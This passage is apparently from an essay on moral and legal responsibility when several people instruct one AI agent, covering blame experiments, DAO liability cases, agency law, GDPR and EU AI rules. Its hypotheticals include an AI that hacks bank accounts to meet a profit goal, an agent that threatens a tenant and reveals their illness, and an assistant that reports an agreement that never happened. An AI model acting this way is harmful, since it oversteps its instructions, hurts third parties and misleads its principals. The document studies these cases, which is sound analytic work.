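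Hiding who did what did not protect the members as a group. Participants who knew neither the proposer nor the sizes of the votes still deducted 26.7 of their 30 points on average, compared with 29.2 for those who knew both, but they chose whom to punish more or less at random. Participants gave up nothing by deducting points, which probably encouraged them to do it. Still, an angry victim may blame someone even if the principals keep no record of their instructions.

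### Blame among users, developers and AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants read about a user who asks an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the blame of the AI and the user on separate scales from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78.4 and the user 45.

A second study, with about 160 people, varied what the user had asked for. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user asked only for money, the user's score fell to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. The scores were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal itself.

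In the die game, people asked for much more cheating when they could state a goal and leave the method to the machine. Observers judging the story blamed the user much less for an instruction of that kind. Vague instructions may therefore make wrongdoing both easier to request and safer for the person requesting it. The comparison is imperfect, because the user in the story had an innocent goal, while someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" in the die game can guess that the machine will cheat. Observers who knew this might blame that person more.

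Blaming the AI creates a further problem when someone has to pay, because an AI has no money and is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. Each considered two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. In one case, scammers faked a woman's kidnapping with a voice cloned from her TikTok videos, and her husband failed to check whether it was real.

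About 36 percent of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told all participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed it, the user and the victim. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, rather than the company, in between 27 and 73 percent of the cases in which people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this "blame leakage" with what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame for an automated system. A property manager who approves an AI agent's filings could easily be blamed in this way.

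In the last stage, some participants learned about legal rules under which a small change in the percentages can greatly change who pays. For example, a victim with any fault might get nothing. Few of them moved their percentages across such a threshold.

None of these experiments on AI involved several people instructing one system. An untested guess, which combines results from human committees with results from single users, is that observers would blame whoever proposed the instruction and would blame everyone less if the AI chose the method. But people might treat the AI as another member of the committee, or they might blame the principals more because several of them had a chance to notice the problem.

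### Do people treat blame as a fixed total?

The committee experiments showed no sign that three people who vote for an unfair split attract more blame in total than two, which should be possible if there is no fixed amount of blame to divide. In Bartling and colleagues' results, the voters together lost about 4.2 points when all three chose the unequal split and between 4.0 and 4.3 when only two did. In Kraus's results, they lost 3.2 points after a unanimous vote and between 4.1 and 4.8 after a 2–1 vote.

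The rules of the game may explain this, however. A person who paid to punish could take away at most 7 points in total, so anyone who wanted to punish three voters harshly had to spread the points more thinly. Punishing also cost the same whether the person took away 1 point or 7. Nguyen and colleagues required the percentages to add up to 100, and Duch and colleagues analyzed each member's share of the punishment. Designs like these can show whom people blame most, but not whether people think there is a fixed amount of blame to divide.

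Carro and Lagnado used a separate scale for each party, and the scores for the AI and the user in their first study add up to 123.4. This is not 23 percent too much blame, because 100 was only the top of each scale. Participants did not divide a fixed total between the two when they were free not to. But when the researchers added a developer to the story, people saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, while their view of the AI's role did not change. That could be an instance of the pie fallacy, or mentioning a developer may have made the hacking seem more like a design fault, which would be a sensible reason to think differently about the user.

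### From how people blame to who deserves it

If a large survey found that most people would blame A for the eviction because A was the first partner to answer the agent's form, that would not make A more blameworthy than B, who made the same mistake about the exemption. People can be wrong about blame, and some of the patterns in these experiments look like mistakes. It is hard to see why a committee member who voted against the proposal should deserve punishment for holding the most votes, or why a scam victim should be more at fault because a machine cannot be blamed under the law. Carro and Lagnado say they aim to explain people's judgments, not recommend them.

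Punishment in a game is also an imperfect measure of blame. A person with 1 point may take points from someone with 9 just to narrow the gap, or out of anger.

Philosophers do rely on judgments about cases, though, such as the judgment about the two senators that counts against the strategy test. Participants in two countries punished people who had voted together for an unfair result, which is some further evidence against the test. Such evidence is stronger if people knew the relevant facts, had time to think, and gave the same answer when the researchers changed something that should not matter. The difference in punishment between the first voter and the completing voter does not seem stable under such changes.

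Experiments are more directly useful for predicting how a procedure will affect the people who use it. For instance, researchers can test whether a voting rule makes people careless. An operator could randomly give some teams an agent that acts on any one member's request and others an agent that lets any member object, then compare how often the two groups open the relevant file before answering.

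Such findings can also change what an operator ought to foresee. Before this research, an operator might reasonably have seen a dial as just a convenient way to set a goal. An operator who now gives landlords a dial marked "maximize rent collected" has good reason to expect that some will use it to ask for things they would never put in writing. If the agent then threatens a tenant, the landlords may be to blame for turning the dial, and the operator for offering it without limiting what the agent could do.

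## How does the law divide liability for jointly instructed acts?

If several landlords jointly instruct an AI agent and it threatens a tenant who then sues, a court must order someone to pay or dismiss the claim, even if philosophers still disagree about who is to blame. The judgment may not show who did wrong, but lawyers have tested their rules on real losses, with defendants who disappear, go bankrupt or blame the software.

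### Votes that software carries out

The closest cases concern decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which people vote with tokens and software carries out the result. Two of them arose from bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner that ran software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to a DAO, which later became Ooki DAO. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California quoted Kistner's explanation of the plan in a public call. He said that when regulators asked them to comply, they could do nothing because "we've given it all to the community".

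In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, sued the DAO for offering trades without the required registration. It also settled with the two founders for a $250,000 penalty, holding them liable partly for controlling the old company and partly for voting in the DAO. The CFTC argued that anyone who votes a token to affect a DAO's decision joins an unincorporated association, and that the members of a for-profit association are personally liable for its debts.

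In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, Mersinger (2022), one of the agency's own commissioners, objected that a token holder who votes once, on a matter unrelated to the DAO's violations, would be liable for them, while one who never votes would not. Such a rule discourages voting, even by people who want to make the DAO obey the law. Mersinger would have based liability on culpability instead of status. The founders had knowingly set up the DAO to continue an illegal business and had kept promoting it, which was enough to make them liable for aiding and abetting. This approach ties liability much more closely to blame and would not hold most ordinary voters liable.

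The DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), assumed that the CFTC's factual allegations were true and entered judgment against the DAO as an association. McGinley (2023), in *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, reported a penalty of $643,542 and permanent bans on trading and registration. The judge had earlier rejected the argument that people who cast different votes at different times have not agreed to anything together. As Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025) explains, sharing the purpose of governing the DAO through its treasury was enough. Many philosophers would require more than a shared purpose before blaming a group.

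*Sarcuni* arose from a theft in November 2021, when one of the developers opened a phishing email and a hacker took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. Nineteen users sued for negligence, alleging that the DAO had properly secured only one of the three blockchains it used and that its plan to repay everyone would take thousands of years.

Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether or not they intend to. Each partner can be liable for everything the partnership owes. The DAO's token holders could propose and vote on decisions, and could vote to pay themselves from the treasury, so the court found it plausible that anyone who held a token was a partner. Leveragebox allegedly operated the trading platform when the hack happened, but the claim against the company failed because the users had not alleged that it held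 tokens. A token holder who had never heard of the security problem was therefore more exposed to liability than Leveragebox.

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria used a narrower test of who counts as a partner. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency, uses it to earn fees and lets holders of its tokens vote on how to run the business. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens, sold them at a loss, and sued Lido and four investment firms because Lido had not registered the tokens as securities. He argued that only people who could participate meaningfully in running the business were partners, which would exclude many small holders.

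Three of the firms plausibly met this test. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, and Andreessen Horowitz had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. The case against Dragonfly was weaker, but it had used its tokens to vote for selling more tokens to itself. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens.

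The table shows who would be personally exposed on each theory.

| Token holder | CFTC settlement | *Sarcuni* | *Samuels* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small holder who voted for the harmful proposal | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Small holder who voted against it | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Small holder who never voted | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Large investor active in governance who voted against it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

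Under all of these theories, it doesn't matter which way a person voted. Someone who fought a harmful proposal could still have to pay for it, and under the CFTC's theory they would have been safer not voting. The test in *Samuels* comes closest to tracking moral responsibility, since people with real influence can usually do more to prevent harm, but liability under that test still doesn't depend on how they used their influence.

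A DAO can also limit its members' liability by registering as a limited liability company. Its members then usually risk only what they put in, even if they vote exactly as before. People who click on Botto's pictures without owning any part of the project are probably not partners in it under any of these theories.

These rulings leave the law unsettled. The founders settled, Ooki DAO defaulted, and the other two courts decided only that the claims could go ahead, assuming the allegations were true. Chhabria left open whether the evidence would show a partnership of the founders alone or of everyone who held a token. In a 2023 case about another DAO, *Houghton v. Leshner*, a California federal court also let claims against alleged partners proceed. According to Bloomberg Government, by September 2025 no court had decided on the merits that a DAO can be sued, and only federal courts in California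 had considered the question.

### Coprincipals, and agents that are not people

If the three partners employed a human manager, a court could use ordinary agency law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, calls people who jointly appoint an agent for the same matter *coprincipals*. A contract the manager made with the partners' authority would bind all three. If the manager wrongfully revealed the tenant's illness in the course of the job, all three partners could have to pay damages, even if none of them had been careless.

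The departments in the sales campaign are not coprincipals, because the company is the only principal and they act on its behalf. Botto's voters are probably not coprincipals either, because a person does not appoint an agent by clicking on a picture.

These rules don't fit AI agents well. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent in the legal sense. An instrument cannot commit a wrong, so its users cannot be liable for its wrongs in the way an employer can be for an employee's. The tenant would normally have to show that the partners, the operator or the developer had been careless, or that the software was defective. The tenant might therefore win compensation for a letter sent by a human manager but not for the same letter sent by an AI agent.

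Courts could remove this difference by treating AI agents like employees when assigning liability. They would then have to decide whose employee a shared agent was when it acted on one partner's message. For a human manager, that depends on whether the other partners had authorized the manager to act on one partner's word, or had led outsiders to think so. For an AI, the question would be easier to answer if the operator wrote down whose instructions count, and for what.

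### Who pays when one defendant cannot?

When several people are liable, a court has to decide how much the victim can collect from each. Under *proportionate* liability, each defendant pays only their own share. Under *joint and several* liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays more than their share can try to recover the excess from the others.

Suppose a court awards the tenant $9,000 for the wrongful eviction and finds A and B each 40 percent at fault and C 20 percent. A is bankrupt and pays nothing.

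| Rule | B pays | C pays | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $3,600 | $1,800 | $5,400 |
| Joint and several, with A's share divided between B and C | $6,000 | $3,000 | $9,000 |
| Joint and several, where C pays everything and recovers only B's own share | $3,600 | $5,400 | $9,000 |

Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays according to their fault, but the tenant, who did nothing wrong, loses the share that A is too bankrupt to pay. Joint and several liability protects the tenant but may leave C, the least at fault, paying the most. Some legal systems combine the two rules. In California, defendants are generally jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as moving costs, but each pays only their own share for harms such as distress. Partners in a general partnership, however, can normally be held liable for everything the partnership owes, including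 damages for distress.

The difference matters more as the group grows. One user in *Sarcuni* lost only $800. If 10,000 token holders were each liable for only an equal share, that user would have to collect 8 cents from each. Under joint and several liability, the user could claim the full $800 from a single investment firm, and the firm could pursue the others. Chhabria similarly noted that Lido's investors could bring other partners into the case or seek contributions from them later.

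### Knowledge and control spread across a group

Some laws penalize a company only if it knew what it was doing, which is hard to prove when each employee knew a different part. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals. A federal appeals court allowed the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew.

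Other courts have resisted this idea of *collective knowledge*. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court held that jurors could not find that a contractor had knowingly made false claims just by adding together what different employees innocently knew. The worry is that a company could be found dishonest even though nobody in it had acted dishonestly.

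In the sales campaign, a court that combined what IT and sales knew could find that the company knew it was writing to people who had asked it not to. Otherwise, the customers would need to find one employee who knew about both the plan and the requests. The AI agent may have had access to both, but courts have not settled when information in an AI system counts as its user's knowledge. A negligence claim avoids this problem because it is enough to show that the company should have checked.

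Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people or organizations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are *joint controllers*. They must agree on how to divide the work of complying, but a victim can enforce their rights against any of them. Each controller responsible for the harm is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

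A party can be a controller of data without having seen it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook of data about the page's visitors, even though the administrator received only anonymous statistics. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it held that a shop that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterward.

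If the partners were in Europe, they would probably be joint controllers of the tenant's file, because they decided together to recover the rent using an agent with access to it. The letter to the employer is harder to classify, because none of the partners decided to disclose the illness and the agent chose the means. A court might say that the partners chose the means when they gave the agent the file and an email account. Or it might divide the process into stages, as in *Fashion ID*, and ask who decided on each. It could then find that nobody had decided on the stage that did the harm.

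### Laws written with AI in mind

Dolphin CL, a company defending Lido, told the court that Lido was only software, which ran without human management and so could not be sued. Users of AI may be tempted to copy this argument. Chhabria replied that Lido had allegedly made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and hired more than 70 people, which are the actions of an entity run by people. A DAO that gave its staff's work to AI agents would have a stronger version of Dolphin's argument, although people would still have set it up and be voting on its decisions.

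Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants are not automatically liable, and can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

These remaining defenses are the ones that people who share an agent are most likely to use. A can no longer say that the agent wrote the letter by itself, but can still say that C's message prompted it and that nobody could have expected the result. It is also unclear how little a person can do and still count as having "used" an AI. The partners surely used theirs, but someone who casts one vote among thousands may only have told others how to use the AI.

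The European Union has revised its rules on defective products to cover software, including AI. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technical evidence is too complex, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

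The directive would help in only some of the partners' cases, because it covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If a defect in the agent stopped it from ordering the boiler repair, and carbon monoxide poisoned the tenant, the tenant could sue the agent's manufacturer. The manufacturer could not reduce its liability merely because the partners had also contributed by voting badly. But the directive would not cover a disclosure or an eviction that caused only embarrassment and expense.

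It also doesn't deal much with the people giving the instructions. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so the partners would not be liable under it unless, for example, they had substantially modified the agent. Courts will also have to decide when an agent's trouble handling several principals counts as a defect. If a company sells an assistant for team use and the assistant reports an agreement that never happened, as in Rupert's meeting, users could reasonably argue that it is not as safe as they were entitled to expect. The company has a stronger argument if it sold the assistant for one user and a team shared the password, though it may have to anticipate some misuse.

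The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, nonprofessional purposes. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers' duties include managing risks and making human oversight possible. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

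These roles correspond only roughly to developers, operators and principals. The operator that sells the partners' form may be the provider, with the partners as deployers because they use the agent in their business. A person voting on a picture for fun would be neither. The Act has no counterpart to the GDPR's rules on joint controllers, so it leaves open how three deployers of one agent should divide the work of overseeing it. It also provides for fines rather than damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

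### Can a legal rule fill a moral gap?

Suppose the partners, the operator and the developer all took proper care, the agent revealed the tenant's illness anyway, and a strict liability rule makes the developer pay. On one view, the payment doesn't close any gap in moral responsibility that existed before the judgment. The tenant receives some money, perhaps from an insurer, but nobody has been shown to have done wrong.

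Others think that liability without fault can reflect a real kind of responsibility. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in 1988 that people who act are in effect betting on the results. They take the credit and the profit when things go well, so it is fair that they bear the losses when things go badly. This argument applies much better to members of a DAO who share its income than to a chatbot's raters, who may gain nothing from how the chatbot turns out. Like strict answerability, it gives people a reason to respond to harm they did not culpably cause. But Honoré distinguished this responsibility from blameworthiness, so his argument cannot show that people who were not at fault are to blame.

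The law can do more before a harm occurs, because legal duties affect what people can reasonably expect of each other. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it is reckless where the law requires everyone to keep right. Suppose a statute required anyone who set up a shared agent to name one person to review its letters. An operator that named nobody could no longer excuse itself by saying it had expected the partners to check. A reviewer who approved the letter without reading it would also be at fault, whereas without the statute each partner might reasonably have left the checking to someone else. The statute would do nothing about a letter already sent, or about one that a careful reviewer could not have recognized as harmful.
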